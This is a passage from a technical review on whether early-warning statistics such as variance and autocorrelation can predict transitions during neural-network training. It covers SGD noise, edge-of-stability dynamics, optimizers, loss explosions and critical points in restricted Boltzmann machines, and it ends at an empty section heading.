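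The matching condition is hard to meet in practice. Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026), in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature*, point out that each training example has one fixed label. A model that matched the data would have to give that label probability 1, which takes infinitely large weights. Schmid and Murray add that with noise-free targets, the gradient noise vanishes at a minimum that fits every example, whatever its curvature. A network that has memorized its training set, as in grokking, is close to this case.

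Zhang and colleagues measured the relationship in networks trained to fit nearly all their training examples. They computed the noise variance and the curvature along the 1,000 directions of highest curvature within a single fully connected layer. A power law, $s^2 \propto h^\gamma$, fitted very well, with $\gamma$ close to 1 for squared-error loss and about 1.4 for cross-entropy. They trace this to the fact that the Hessian is the mean of the individual examples' curvatures, while the noise depends on the mean of their squares, so examples with very high curvature contribute more to the noise. They prove that, near a minimum, the exponent of any such power law must lie between 1 and 2.

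An exponent above 1 makes the variance fall as the valley flattens, since $V$ is then proportional to $h^{\gamma-1}$ for small $\eta h$. With $\gamma = 1.4$, the variance in the example drops from 0.053 at $h = 1$ to 0.020 at $h = 0.1$. However, these exponents come from comparing many directions at one moment. An early-warning statistic would have to be measured along one direction as its curvature changes, and the same exponent may not apply in that case. The fits also leave out the flattest directions, where $h$ is close to 0.

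The variance of the weights is more direct evidence. Ignashin, Radovskaya and colleagues (*Why SGD is not Brownian Motion*, 2026) trained a small language model with 6.6 million parameters, then launched 50 runs from the same point, each with its own random batches. Along the 20 sharpest directions, the variance across runs levelled off at roughly the same value regardless of curvature, and that value grew in proportion to the learning rate. Proportional noise predicts this when $\eta h$ is small.

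In a smaller model, for which Ignashin and colleagues could compute the whole Hessian, the variance in nearly flat directions instead kept growing for as long as they watched. Their theory includes a small amount of noise that remains even at zero curvature, $s^2 = c(h+\epsilon)$. Near the flat limit, the variance then settles at about $\eta c(1+\epsilon/h)/2$, which is only twice its plateau value when $h$ has fallen to $\epsilon$. The variance therefore still diverges as $h$ approaches 0, but the growth appears late, and the variance takes on the order of $1/(\eta h)$ steps to reach its final value. A direction that is flat for the whole run also has an autocorrelation close to 1, even when no transition is approaching. A high value in one direction is therefore weak evidence of an approaching transition unless the curvature there used to be higher.

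Noise that weakens in flatter regions also changes the risk of a jump between valleys. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, trained small networks to recognize handwritten digits. At various checkpoints they switched to full-batch gradient descent, which has no batch noise and descends into the valley the network occupies. Early checkpoints led to clearly different solutions, judged by which test images the networks got wrong. Checkpoints after a certain time all led to similar ones. A higher learning rate or a smaller batch postponed this freezing. In their explanation, the valleys get flatter as training proceeds, the noise fades with them, and the barriers between valleys grow. The noise would then become less able to push the network out of its valley as the curvature falls. The ball-in-a-valley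 picture with constant shaking does not allow for this.

### The edge of stability

Networks often reach the steep limit without deliberate tuning. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues trained networks with full-batch gradient descent and found that the sharpness, the largest curvature, climbs during early training to about $2/\eta$, then hovers there while the loss keeps falling unevenly. They named this regime the edge of stability. The quadratic model predicts that the weights should diverge once the sharpness crosses $2/\eta$, so some effect that the model omits must prevent this.

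Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, describe the accepted explanation, which Alex Damian, Eshaan Nichani and Jason Lee published in 2023. Ordinary descent tends to carry the network towards sharper regions. Once the sharpness passes $2/\eta$, the weights swing back and forth across the ravine with growing amplitude. The walls of the ravine are not equally steep along its whole length, and averaged over a swing, the gradient pushes the network towards the part where they are gentler. The sharpness drops below $2/\eta$, the oscillation dies down, and the climb begins again. With $S$ for the sharpness and $x$ for the displacement across the ravine, each step changes the sharpness by about

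$$S_{t+1}-S_t \approx \eta\left(p - \frac{q}{2}\,x_t^2\right)$$

where $p$ is the rate at which descent raises the sharpness and $q$ is the strength of the opposing push. The two balance when the mean of $x^2$ is $2p/q$.

Batch noise keeps $x$ moving even below the limit, so the balance comes at a lower sharpness. The variance formula of the quadratic model gives the size of the gap. At a small distance $\Delta$ below $2/\eta$, the variance is about $\eta s^2/(2\Delta)$. Setting this equal to $2p/q$ gives

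$$\Delta = \frac{\eta q s^2}{4p}$$

which is the result that Liao and colleagues derive for stochastic gradient descent. In the running example, suppose that the balance requires a variance of 0.5. With $s = 1$ the sharpness then settles at 19.9. Doubling $s$, as a batch a quarter of the size would, lowers it to about 19.6. Liao and colleagues report that their formula agrees with the gaps they measured in several types of image classifier at different batch sizes and learning rates.

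Schmid and Murray consider this account incomplete, because batch noise also spreads the weights in other directions, and that spread affects the sharpness too. They also include the variation in curvature from batch to batch. On average over batches, the variance is multiplied by $(1-\eta h)^2 + r\eta^2h^2$ per step, where $r$ is the variance of the batch curvature relative to its squared mean. This factor reaches 1 at a curvature of $2/(\eta(1+r))$. If $r$ were 0.1, the limit in the example would fall from 20 to 18.2. This limit applies to the average over many runs, and a typical single run can stay bounded somewhat beyond it. Schmid and Murray tested their equations only on networks of up to a few thousand parameters.

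*Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues, 2026) uses a different measure for training with batches, called Batch Sharpness. It is the curvature of a batch's loss along that batch's own gradient, averaged over batches. Earlier work by two of the same researchers found that Batch Sharpness levels off at $2/\eta$ under plain stochastic gradient descent, even when the ordinary sharpness stays well below that value.

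A plateau in curvature could have other causes, so Andreyev and colleagues tested whether it marked the stability limit by disturbing the run, as the laser experimenters did with their kicks. They restarted training from a checkpoint with a slightly higher learning rate or a smaller batch. When the change pushed Batch Sharpness above its plateau, the loss spiked, and the run then settled near the new, lower plateau. They also warn that oscillations in the loss are not enough to show instability, because batch noise also causes them.

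A network at the edge of stability shows slow recovery and large fluctuations along its sharpest direction, often for most of the run. These accompany ordinary progress on the loss, and no new ability need emerge. An alarm triggered whenever a network is near a stability limit would therefore go off in a great many runs. Self-stabilization also counteracts any trend in the variance, because it holds the variance near $2p/q$ as long as $p$ and $q$ stay the same.

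Lee and Lee (2026), in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, trained the same image classifier with ten optimizers and learning rates from $10^{-7}$ up to where training broke down. At low learning rates, the sharpness fell from its starting value and the runs never reached the edge of stability. At intermediate rates the sharpness rose, and at high rates it followed the limit set by the learning rate. They also recorded the cosine between successive gradients, which is close to 1 when successive steps point the same way. It stayed near 1 at low learning rates and dropped rapidly near the edge, as the quadratic model suggests it should once steps begin to overshoot. Two runs on the same task can therefore differ in their fluctuations because of the learning rate alone, so a comparison between runs that do and do not develop an ability should keep the learning rate the same.

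### Momentum and Adam

Momentum replaces the current gradient with a running sum of past gradients, each one discounted by a factor $\beta$ per step. In the quadratic model with constant noise, the lag-1 autocorrelation becomes

$$\rho = 1-\frac{\eta h}{1+\beta}$$

and the variance becomes

$$V = \frac{\eta s^2(1+\beta)}{(1-\beta)\,h\,\big(2(1+\beta)-\eta h\big)}$$

With momentum, the flat limit stays at $h = 0$ and the steep limit moves up to $2(1+\beta)/\eta$, but the statistics between them change a lot. With $\eta = 0.1$, $s = 1$ and the common choice $\beta = 0.9$, a direction with curvature 1 has an autocorrelation of 0.95 and a variance of 0.51, compared with 0.90 and 0.053 without momentum. That variance is nearly the same as at curvature 0.1 without momentum, although the landscape has not changed. An alarm threshold calibrated with one optimizer therefore can't be used with another.

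With small batches, momentum lowers the steep limit instead of raising it. Andreyev and colleagues trained image classifiers on 8,000 images and found that Batch Sharpness levelled off at about $2(1+\beta)/\eta$ for large batches but at about $2(1-\beta)/\eta$ for batches of up to 16 images. For $\eta = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.9$, these are 38 and 2, compared with 20 for plain gradient descent. They attribute the lower value to momentum amplifying the fluctuations between batches, which the constant-noise formula leaves out. A broad range of batch sizes in between gives intermediate plateaus, and they think much practical training on this type of data falls in that range. There is a proof that Batch Sharpness determines stability for plain stochastic gradient descent, but they have none for momentum and rely on the restart experiments instead.

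Even the sign of the autocorrelation depends on the optimizer. Plain gradient descent reaches the steep limit by alternating between two sides, which makes the lag-1 autocorrelation negative. Lee and Lee include versions of Grokfast, an optimizer designed to speed up grokking by amplifying slowly changing gradients, that can reach the limit through a slower oscillation. In one version, the phase advances by 30 degrees per step, so a full cycle takes 12 steps. Close to the limit, the lag-1 autocorrelation then tends to the cosine of 30 degrees, or +0.87. A researcher who expected a negative value would mistake this positive one for a sign of a flattening valley.

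Adam divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradients, so the weight behaves as if its learning rate were $\eta$ divided by that estimate. The relevant sharpness is then the largest eigenvalue of the rescaled Hessian, which Lee and Lee write as $P^{-1/2}HP^{-1/2}$, where $P$ is the diagonal matrix of these estimates. The ordinary sharpness can therefore be far above or below $2/\eta$ without indicating how close an Adam run is to instability. The estimates also change during training, so a weight's autocorrelation can change while the curvature stays the same.

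Adam may also bring back the rise in variance that curvature-dependent noise removes. In an idealized case, a weight lies along a single Hessian direction, there is no momentum, and the gradients are mostly noise, so $P$ is about equal to $s$. Dividing by $s$ then gives every step the same amount of noise, whatever the curvature. With $s^2 = h$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the variance rises from 0.053 at curvature 1 to 0.16 at curvature 0.1, while plain stochastic gradient descent gives 0.050 at curvature 0.1. Many grokking experiments use Adam, so two studies could disagree about whether variance rises only because they used different optimizers. Real Hessian directions mix many weights, however, so the exact numbers are unlikely to hold in a network.

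### Loss explosions

Self-stabilization sometimes fails, and the loss shoots up and never recovers. This is called a loss explosion, and it can waste weeks of computation. One cause is a learning rate that is too high, which lowers the sharpness at which training becomes unstable. Another is low-precision arithmetic, in which rounding errors can accumulate.

In *Spectral Alignment as Predictor of Loss Explosion in Neural Network Training*, Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025) looked for a warning that comes before the loss explodes. A layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, which amplifies one input direction more than any other. Spectral Alignment is the cosine of the angle between an input and that direction, computed for each input in a batch. In a healthy layer, some values are positive and some negative. If nearly all have the same sign, the layer treats different inputs alike, and Qiu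 and colleagues argue that the matrix then keeps growing until the loss explodes.

They made the loss explode in two language models. The first was a 12-layer transformer trained in low precision, and its loss exploded at about step 11,000. By step 6,671 the average alignment in one layer had dropped below −0.2, while in a stable run it stayed near zero. The second had about half a billion parameters and was trained at five times the learning rate of its stable counterpart. Its average alignment fell to about −0.2 by step 76, and its loss exploded near step 647. The drop in alignment therefore preceded the explosion by roughly 4,300 steps in the first model and 570 in the second.

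More familiar measurements gave no consistent signal. Gradient size fell from 0.08 to 0.01 before the first explosion and stayed low in both runs of the second pair. The largest amplification factor of the weights reached 7.5 in a stable run of one model but was only about 2.5 before the other model failed.

Each case compares a single failing run with a single stable one, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. Qiu and colleagues also chose which layer to examine after finding where the failing run had gone wrong. Someone monitoring a new run would have to watch every layer, which raises the chance of a false alarm. Qiu and colleagues did not measure sharpness in these experiments, so it is not certain that either model crossed the steep limit. Crossing the limit fits the failure at the higher learning rate best. The low-precision failure could have happened well inside the stable range, in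 which case no measurement of curvature would have predicted it.

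## Why non-stationary training breaks the standard measurement

The formulas for variance and autocorrelation assume a stable state, a slowly changing control parameter, constant noise and a measured signal with a substantial component along the softening direction. Training breaks each of these assumptions to some degree, and several of the violations raise the statistics even when no transition is approaching.

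In *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026) express the timing requirement as an ordering of three time scales, in which the noise varies fastest, the system responds more slowly, and the control parameter changes more slowly still. The system is then nearly stationary, which means its average, variance and autocorrelation hardly change within a measurement window. In stochastic gradient descent, the noise changes at every step, and the recovery time along a direction with curvature $h$ is about $1/(\eta h)$ steps. The ordering therefore holds only if the curvature takes much longer than $1/(\eta h)$ steps to change.

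### Looking for a control parameter

An ecologist can often identify the condition that pushes a lake or a fish stock towards its threshold. But when a network trains on a fixed dataset, its weights change because the loss is not yet at a minimum, and the step count only measures how long training has run.

The amount of data seen is the easiest candidate for a control parameter to log. But it grows with every training step, so an experimenter can't hold it fixed and wait for the network to settle, as Marconi and colleagues did with the pump power of their laser. Masuda's forecasting method also relies on a control parameter that advances evenly, and equal amounts of data may not move a network equally far towards a transition.

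The weight norm, or overall size of the weights, is a more plausible control parameter for grokking, since weight decay slowly removes the memorized part of the solution. An experimenter could hold the norm fixed by rescaling the weights after every step. However, the norm is part of the network's state, so fluctuations in the weights also change the supposed control parameter.

The learning rate acts on training from outside, and the experimenter knows its value at every step. Many schedules lower it towards zero by the end of training. In a direction with curvature 1 and constant noise, a cut from 0.1 to 0.001 raises the lag-1 autocorrelation from 0.90 to 0.999 and lowers the variance from 0.053 to 0.0005. Both changes occur in every run with that schedule, whether or not a transition is coming.

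In *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, Wang, He and Cui (2026) avoid this problem in small models by using the strength of a penalty term in the loss as the control parameter. They let the model settle at each strength before they measure it, so their curves compare settled models. A single training run that is still acquiring a new ability doesn't provide a series of settled models to compare.

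Even a plateau may not be a resting point. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that have no steady state left but change so slowly that they seem to be at rest. It also notes that the classical picture assumes the control parameter changes infinitely slowly. When conditions change fast enough, the whole valley can move away while the system stays roughly where it was, and the system can end up in a different valley. This is called rate-induced tipping, and it can happen without the old valley flattening first. A sudden increase in the learning rate has a similar effect, because the limit on steepness drops at once while the weights stay where they are.

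### Trends in the loss

Suppose that a quantity changes by $a$ per step over a window of $W$ steps. Even without noise, its values in the window have a variance of

$$\frac{a^2(W^2-1)}{12}$$

If a loss falls by 0.1 over 1,000 steps, then $|a| = 0.0001$ and the trend adds about 0.0008 to the variance. If the batch-to-batch noise in the loss has a standard deviation of 0.02, its variance is 0.0004, so the trend contributes about twice as much as the noise.

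The trend also pushes the measured autocorrelation towards 1. If the noise is independent from step to step, its true lag-1 autocorrelation is zero, but the measured value in this window would be about 0.68, which is the trend's share of the total variance. A window twice as long on the same slope would give 0.89.

A steady slope in the loss inflates the variance and autocorrelation by the same amount in every window, but a steepening slope makes them rise from one window to the next. Both climb when the loss moves from a plateau into a descent, so an alarm at that point detects a change that has already started.

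Subtracting a fitted straight line removes a straight trend, but loss curves usually bend. If the same fall of 0.1 follows a parabola that levels off at the end of the window, subtracting the line leaves a variance of about 0.00006, or 14% of the noise variance. A more flexible curve would leave less, but it would also remove the slow fluctuations that matter near the flat limit. With $\eta = 0.001$ and $h = 0.1$, a fluctuation lasts about 10,000 steps. In a single run, nobody can reliably distinguish it from a drift over the same 10,000 steps.

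### How slowly the curvature has to change

The variance can follow the curvature only if the curvature changes by a small fraction of itself during one recovery time. This gives a limit on the change per step:

$$|h_{t+1}-h_t| \ll \eta h^2$$

With $\eta = 0.001$ and $h = 0.1$, the right-hand side is 0.00001 per step. At that rate the curvature would reach zero in 10,000 steps, so the softening must take far longer. The limit is much higher for sharper directions. A direction with curvature 10 recovers in about 100 steps, and its limit is 0.1 per step.

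The condition gets harder to meet as the curvature along the direction falls, because the limit shrinks with the square of the curvature. Suppose the curvature falls evenly from 0.1 to 0 over 100,000 steps. The two sides of the condition become equal after about 68,000 steps, when the curvature is about 0.03. From then on the variance lags behind its formula, so the steepest part of the predicted rise doesn't develop before the curvature reaches zero.

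Estimating the variance from one run takes even longer. If the fluctuations are Gaussian, an average over $T$ steps has a relative error of about $\sqrt{2/(\eta h T)}$. Reducing the error to 20% takes 50 recovery times. At a curvature of 0.1, that is 500,000 steps, five times as long as the whole softening in the example.

Noise can also end the useful warning period early by causing a jump before the control parameter reaches its threshold. *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2023) gives an example from this system of currents, which carries warm water north. In the example, the control parameter takes 110 years to reach its threshold. A warning is useful only after the statistics have changed enough to detect in a 50-year window, and only while the average wait for a noise-induced jump is still longer than 50 years.

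### Noise that changes during training

The settings of the optimizer alone can change both statistics. The table uses the quadratic model and starts from a learning rate of 0.1, a curvature of 1 and a gradient noise of $s = 1$:

| Change | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.053 |
| Batch a quarter of the size | 0.90 | 0.21 |
| Learning rate cut to 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.005 |
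| Both of these | 0.99 | 0.020 |
| Curvature falls to 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

A tenfold cut in the learning rate and a tenfold drop in curvature produce the same autocorrelation. The experimenter knows the learning rate and can correct for it by computing $(1-\rho)/\eta$, which equals the curvature. Correcting the variance is harder because the gradient noise can change even when the training settings stay fixed. For example, it can shrink as the network fits its training examples.

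Climate researchers have a related problem with red noise, in which successive disturbances resemble each other. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen derive the autocorrelation of a system with restoring rate $\lambda$ when the memory of the noise decays at its own rate $\beta$:

$$\rho = \frac{\lambda e^{-\beta\Delta t}-\beta e^{-\lambda\Delta t}}{\lambda-\beta}$$

With $\lambda = 2$ and measurements one time unit apart, noise without memory gives an autocorrelation of 0.14. Noise with $\beta = 0.1$ gives 0.95, although the system is just as stable. The formula gives the same result if $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are swapped, so the autocorrelation of one record cannot show whether the system or its noise has slowed down. Any method that uses only that record needs a further assumption to separate the two.

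Niklas Boers proposed a method of this kind in 2021. *Uncertainties in critical slowing down indicators of observation-based fingerprints* (2023) explains that Boers estimated the restoring rate assuming that the noise is correlated and changes over time, to avoid false positives from variance and autocorrelation. Boers and Andreas Morr later treated the red-noise case in *Detection of Approaching Critical Transitions in Natural Systems Driven by Red Noise* (2023). *Probability Estimates of a 21st Century AMOC Collapse* (2024), which uses a simulated collapse of the Atlantic circulation, also describes the restoring rate as more robust to changes in the noise than variance and autocorrelation.

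The type of noise also affects forecasts. In *Impact of spinning on the early-warning signs in non-Markovian stochastic systems* (2026), how fast the variance diverges depends on the length of the noise's memory. A method like Masuda's could therefore misplace the transition.

In training, unlike in the climate, an experimenter can measure the strength of the noise directly by freezing the weights and computing the gradient on many batches. Drawing each batch independently, instead of cycling through the dataset, removes correlations in the noise between steps. Momentum reintroduces some correlation because each update includes past gradients.

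### Recording the wrong direction

Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen also calculate how much a stable direction can hide. They consider a record $Z$ that mixes the softening direction with a stable one. Near a fold, with $r$ as the distance to the threshold, its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(Z) = \frac{\sigma_X^2}{4\sqrt r}+\frac{\sigma_Y^2}{2\mu}$$

where $\sigma_X$ and $\sigma_Y$ are the noise strengths in the softening and stable directions, each weighted by its share in the record, and $\mu$ is the restoring rate of the stable direction. The softening part grows without limit as $r$ falls, while the stable part stays constant.

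Suppose an alarm goes off when the variance is 50% above its value at $r = 0.5$, and $\mu = 1$. If the record contains only the softening direction, the alarm goes off at $r = 0.22$. If it also contains the stable direction, with equal noise in both, the alarm goes off at $r = 0.10$. With ten times more noise in the stable direction, it goes off at $r = 0.0001$, by which point a fluctuation would probably have carried the system across the threshold. Someone who mistakes this mixed record for one of the softening direction alone will also think the threshold is farther away than it is.

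The simulated Atlantic collapse shows how much the choice of record matters. In *Probability Estimates of a 21st Century AMOC Collapse*, restoring rates along 34°S revealed the slowing down best, while statistics along two lines in the North Atlantic, at 26°N and 60°N, did not reveal it. Herrera-Marín (2026), in *Memory operator ensembles indicate proximity to criticality in simulated AMOC transitions*, also studied a collapse in this climate model and found that autocorrelation and variance fell as it approached. Fitting a model of how the circulation at different depths depends on its own past gave an alarm 77 years ahead, compared with 29 years for an indicator based on freshwater transport. However, a blind test on the circulation's recovery did not confirm the same timing rule. In further simulations, the method gave a warning before all four transitions under changing conditions, but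 before none of three rapid collapses caused by noise, for which only a record of a single variable was available.

Inertia can also hide the warning signs if an experimenter records the wrong quantity. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen show that in a system with inertia, the variance of the position grows without limit near the fold while the variance of the velocity stays constant. An optimizer with momentum resembles such a system. The size of its weight updates corresponds to the velocity, so an experimenter who logs only update sizes should not expect to see a valley flatten.

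Transitions to oscillation cause a different problem. *Early warnings of critical transitions through vector autoregression* includes a simulation of a system with one fast and one slow variable approaching a singular Hopf bifurcation, where a steady state gives way to large oscillations. As the system neared the threshold, the slow variable's autocorrelation fell, and the fast variable's rose only unevenly.

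With $X_t$ as the list of all recorded variables at step $t$, the joint regression that the researchers test as a remedy is

$$X_{t+1} = c + A X_t + \varepsilon_t$$

The eigenvalues of the matrix $A$ then replace the lag-1 autocorrelation. For plain stochastic gradient descent on a quadratic loss, they are the multipliers $1-\eta h$, one for each direction. A pair of complex eigenvalues indicates an oscillation. The eigenvalues would therefore distinguish the 12-step oscillation that Lee and Lee found in a Grokfast variant from a flattening valley, although the lag-1 autocorrelation is high in both.

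In the singular Hopf simulation, the eigenvalue closest to instability gave a misleading trend, just as the autocorrelation had. The other eigenvalue, which began much further from instability, showed that the threshold was approaching. Researchers therefore need to follow several eigenvalues, and estimating them takes a lot of data. For two variables, the simulations used windows of 250 to 1,250 points. With 100 variables, $A$ has 10,000 entries, so the method is practical only for a network reduced to a few summary quantities. It also assumes a steady state, and a slow drift can appear in the results as an extra eigenvalue.

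### Variance across copies of a network

An experimenter can save the complete state of a network and its optimizer and start any number of runs from it, which an ecologist can't do with a lake. If each copy trains on its own random batches, the variance at any step can be estimated by comparing the copies at that step. This removes the trend they share and requires no window over time. With $n$ copies and Gaussian fluctuations, the relative standard error of this estimate is about $\sqrt{2/(n-1)}$, or 20% for 50 copies and 9% for 256.

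Ignashin and colleagues did an experiment of this kind with 50 runs. Schmid and Murray used 800 copies of a linear network with eight weights, and 256 copies of a classifier for two handwritten digits with 4,753 weights. The classifier copies started from the same point partway through training and ran for 200 steps. At low and moderate noise, Schmid and Murray's equations predicted the total variance across copies to within 10%. With small batches, a few extreme copies dominated the ensemble, which makes the variance hard to estimate, and at a batch size of 32 the ensemble diverged.

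Copies need time to spread out. They start with no variance at all, and after $t$ steps it has reached only part of its final value $V$:

$$V_t = V\left[1-(1-\eta h)^{2t}\right]$$

With $\eta = 0.001$ and $h = 0.1$, the variance reaches 4% of its final value after 200 steps and 95% after about 15,000. At first it grows by $\eta^2 s^2$ per step regardless of $h$, so a short experiment measures the gradient noise and gives almost no information about the curvature of a flat direction. Running 50 copies for 15,000 steps takes 750,000 training steps per checkpoint.

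The variance across copies can also rise without a weakening pull. Schmid and Murray's linear network passed two saddle points, where the loss curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others. Each time, the copies spread apart along the downward-curving directions and then drew together again. Copies also reach a sudden event at slightly different steps, so the variance between them is large while some have passed it and others have not. This peak comes during the event, so it gives no advance warning.

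Another approach holds the network near a checkpoint while measuring it. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) trains small classifiers of handwritten digits and starts five sampling runs from every saved checkpoint. Each run takes noisy gradient steps with an added pull towards the checkpoint, which limits drift. But the pull also sets a minimum restoring rate. The network would still return to the checkpoint along a direction that had lost all its curvature, so the variance in that direction would not diverge.

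### Pushing the weights and timing the return

The restoring rate can also come from a direct test. Wang and colleagues take a model at equilibrium and push one copy forwards and another backwards along its softest direction. They then follow half the difference between the two runs, so that anything affecting both equally cancels. The result is $N_{90}$, the number of steps until this difference has shrunk to 10% of its starting value:

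$$N_{90} = \frac{\ln 0.1}{\ln(1-\eta h)} \approx \frac{2.3}{\eta h}$$

The measured counts were within 0.6% of this prediction in the small bilinear model. At $\eta = 0.001$ and $h = 0.1$, the test would take about 23,000 steps per copy. The test also requires knowing the softest direction, which is hard to define in a large network where very many directions have almost no curvature.

Schmid and Murray used a one-step version to find the steep limit of a network with 545 weights. At each of 34 points in a run, they made 60,000 pairs of copies, moved the two copies in each pair in opposite directions along the sharpest direction, and gave both the same batch. The average growth of the squared displacement showed whether the network was stable there. This works well near the steep limit, where displacements are about to start growing. At the flat limit, one step with the values above shrinks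 a displacement by only 0.01%, which differences in curvature between batches could easily hide.

In language models, a pushed copy may not return to the original's path. In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026), Liu, Xie and colleagues changed the weights or optimizer state of saved checkpoints by around one part in 100,000, then trained the changed and unchanged copies on identical batches. They ran 364 pairs on models with 77 million and 1.5 billion weights. In the smaller model, 200 steps after a push to the weights at step 2,000, the two copies' updates differed by 96% of their size. When the push came at step 4,000, they differed by only 4%.

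The loss barely reflected the divergence. After 1,000 steps, the copies pushed at step 2,000 disagreed on the most likely next token about 27% of the time, compared with 1 to 1.5% for those pushed at step 4,000, but their average held-out loss differed by at most 0.06 nats. Changes to the optimizer's memory had about as large an effect as changes to the weights, so a fork that copies only the weights would itself disturb training.

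Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found in *The Butterfly Effect* that tiny disturbances reliably make otherwise identical runs diverge during an early chaotic phase, but that this effect fades quickly. In Liu and colleagues' three runs with different random seeds, the most sensitive checkpoints came later, at steps 1,500, 2,000 and 3,500 of 5,000.

When copies separate like this, there is no recovery time to measure. Making the push to the weights ten times larger or smaller barely changed the separation after 200 steps, which Liu and colleagues attribute to saturation. The linear formula for $N_{90}$ doesn't apply in the saturated range, so an experimenter would have to measure the growth earlier, while the copies are still close together. Rapid growth would still be weak evidence of an approaching jump, because Liu and colleagues found it at checkpoints where the loss was falling smoothly.

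## Critical points that have been measured in training

Researchers can avoid many problems of measuring a moving system by holding the weights fixed. They can study copies of a network saved at many points in training, or train many networks with different settings and let each one settle. The best evidence for critical points comes from these experiments. Near the critical point, sometimes the weights slow down and sometimes the output that a fixed set of weights produces slows down. Only slowing in the weights matches the calculations for gradient descent.

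### A generative model that splits into groups

A restricted Boltzmann machine is an early type of generative model. Its visible units represent the data, such as the pixels of an image, and its hidden units represent patterns in the data. The weights between the two layers assign an energy to every combination of units, and combinations with lower energy are more probable. To generate a sample, a program starts from a random state and alternately redraws each layer given the other, many times. Training raises the probability of the training examples.

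Bachtis, Biroli and colleagues (2024), in *Cascade of phase transitions in the training of Energy-based models*, first solved a simple case mathematically, in which a restricted Boltzmann machine with one hidden unit learns data that form two groups, one scattered around a pattern and the other around its exact opposite. Early in training the weights are small, and the machine's samples form a single cloud halfway between the groups. The part of the weights that matches the pattern grows exponentially, which stretches the cloud along the pattern until it splits in two.

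Let $w^2$ be the mean squared weight, counting only the part that matches the pattern. The susceptibility $\chi$ is how far the average sample would shift under a small push along the pattern, and near the split it behaves as

$$\chi \propto \frac{1}{1-w^2}$$

It diverges at $w^2 = 1$, where the cloud splits. The control parameter here is the size of the weights, which training itself increases.

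The susceptibility rises before the split, but late. If $w^2$ grows exponentially from 0.0001 to 1, the susceptibility has doubled only when 7.5% of that time remains, and has reached ten times its starting value only when 1.1% remains. It can also rise without a split. If the data form a single cloud stretched along the pattern, training stops when the machine's cloud matches it. The susceptibility could then climb to 20 and stay there, and an alarm set to go off at 10 would be false.

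Bachtis and colleagues then trained machines with many hidden units on images of handwritten digits, photographs of celebrities and human genetic data. A weight matrix can be written as a sum of patterns, each with a strength called its singular value. In their theory, the first split occurs when the largest singular value reaches 4, or slightly higher if the machine has bias terms. At checkpoints during training, they generated many independent samples, measured how far each one lay along each pattern, and multiplied the variance along each pattern by the number of visible units. By the fluctuation–dissipation relation, this gives the susceptibility.

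For the digits, the susceptibility along the first pattern followed the predicted curve over several powers of ten. The only fitted parameter was the critical singular value, 4.45. The susceptibility along the later patterns rose in the same way, one pattern after another, each when its singular value was close to 4. The critical value for the first pattern was about 4 for the celebrity photographs and 5.25 for the genetic data.

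### How finite-size scaling tests for a critical point

Finite-size scaling tests whether a peak in susceptibility comes from a continuous transition by checking how the peak changes with system size.

Far from the threshold, size makes no difference, and the susceptibility is about 1 divided by the distance to the threshold, in suitable units. At the threshold of a system with $N$ parts, it is finite and grows as $\sqrt N$, as the pitchfork calculation showed. The two rules meet at a distance of about $1/\sqrt N$, so the peak gets taller and narrower as $N$ increases. A system with 100 parts has a peak of height about 10 and width about 0.1, and one with 10,000 parts has a peak of height about 100 and width about 0.01. One formula covers all sizes:

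$$\chi = \sqrt N\;\phi\!\left(\sqrt N\,|\beta-\beta_c|\right)$$

Here $\beta$ is the control parameter, $\beta_c$ is its critical value, and $\phi$ is a function that does not depend on $N$. An experimenter can therefore divide each measured susceptibility by $\sqrt N$, multiply each distance from $\beta_c$ by $\sqrt N$, and plot the results for all $N$ together. At a continuous transition of this type, the curves coincide near the threshold. If the peak's height and width did not depend on $N$, the rescaled curves would separate. The square roots apply to mean-field systems, in which each part responds to the average of many others. Other kinds of continuous transition have different exponents.

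Bachtis and colleagues resized their datasets to several resolutions, which changed the number of visible units but kept the statistics of the data similar. For each of the three datasets, the rescaled curves from different system sizes collapsed onto one another near the first transition, and for the digits the largest systems fitted best. The peak's height and width and the growth of the susceptibility all agree with one theory, which makes these results the strongest evidence covered here of a critical point in a network's training.

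They also measured how many redrawing steps the sampling program took before its state no longer depended on where it started. Near the first transition this number grew as the theory predicts, which is critical slowing down of the sampler at fixed weights. The slowing also affects training, because each gradient estimate requires samples from the machine, which are less accurate when the sampler is slow.

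The splits are continuous, but a sudden jump can occur afterwards. Once a machine trained on the celebrity photographs had split, Bachtis and colleagues pushed its samples towards one group and then back towards the other. The samples jumped between groups at a different strength of push in each direction.

### A threshold without slowing

A network's weights can also pass a sharp threshold with no loss of stability. *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics* (Park, Bocchi and colleagues, 2026) studies a linear network that learns to copy a fixed matrix containing one pattern. The singular values of the network's random initial weights lie in a band with sharp edges. At first the pattern is too weak to stand out from the band. At a critical step, one singular value leaves the band, and its direction begins to align with the pattern.

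For a learning rate $\epsilon$ below 1, an initial weight scale $\sigma_W$ and a ratio $r$ of outputs to inputs, their condition for this threshold gives

$$t_c = \frac{\ln\!\left(1+\sigma_W r^{1/4}\right)}{-\ln(1-\epsilon)}$$

With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\sigma_W = r = 1$, the singular value leaves the band after about 69 steps. The loss in this linear model has the same curvature in every direction throughout training, so a displaced weight covers 1% of its remaining distance to its final value at each step. The lag-1 autocorrelation of the weights would therefore stay at 0.99 and give no warning. Park and colleagues found similar transitions in simulations of nonlinear networks trained on real data, where the curvature does change, so the linear case shows only that such a threshold can occur without slowing down.

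### Training on data from a critical system

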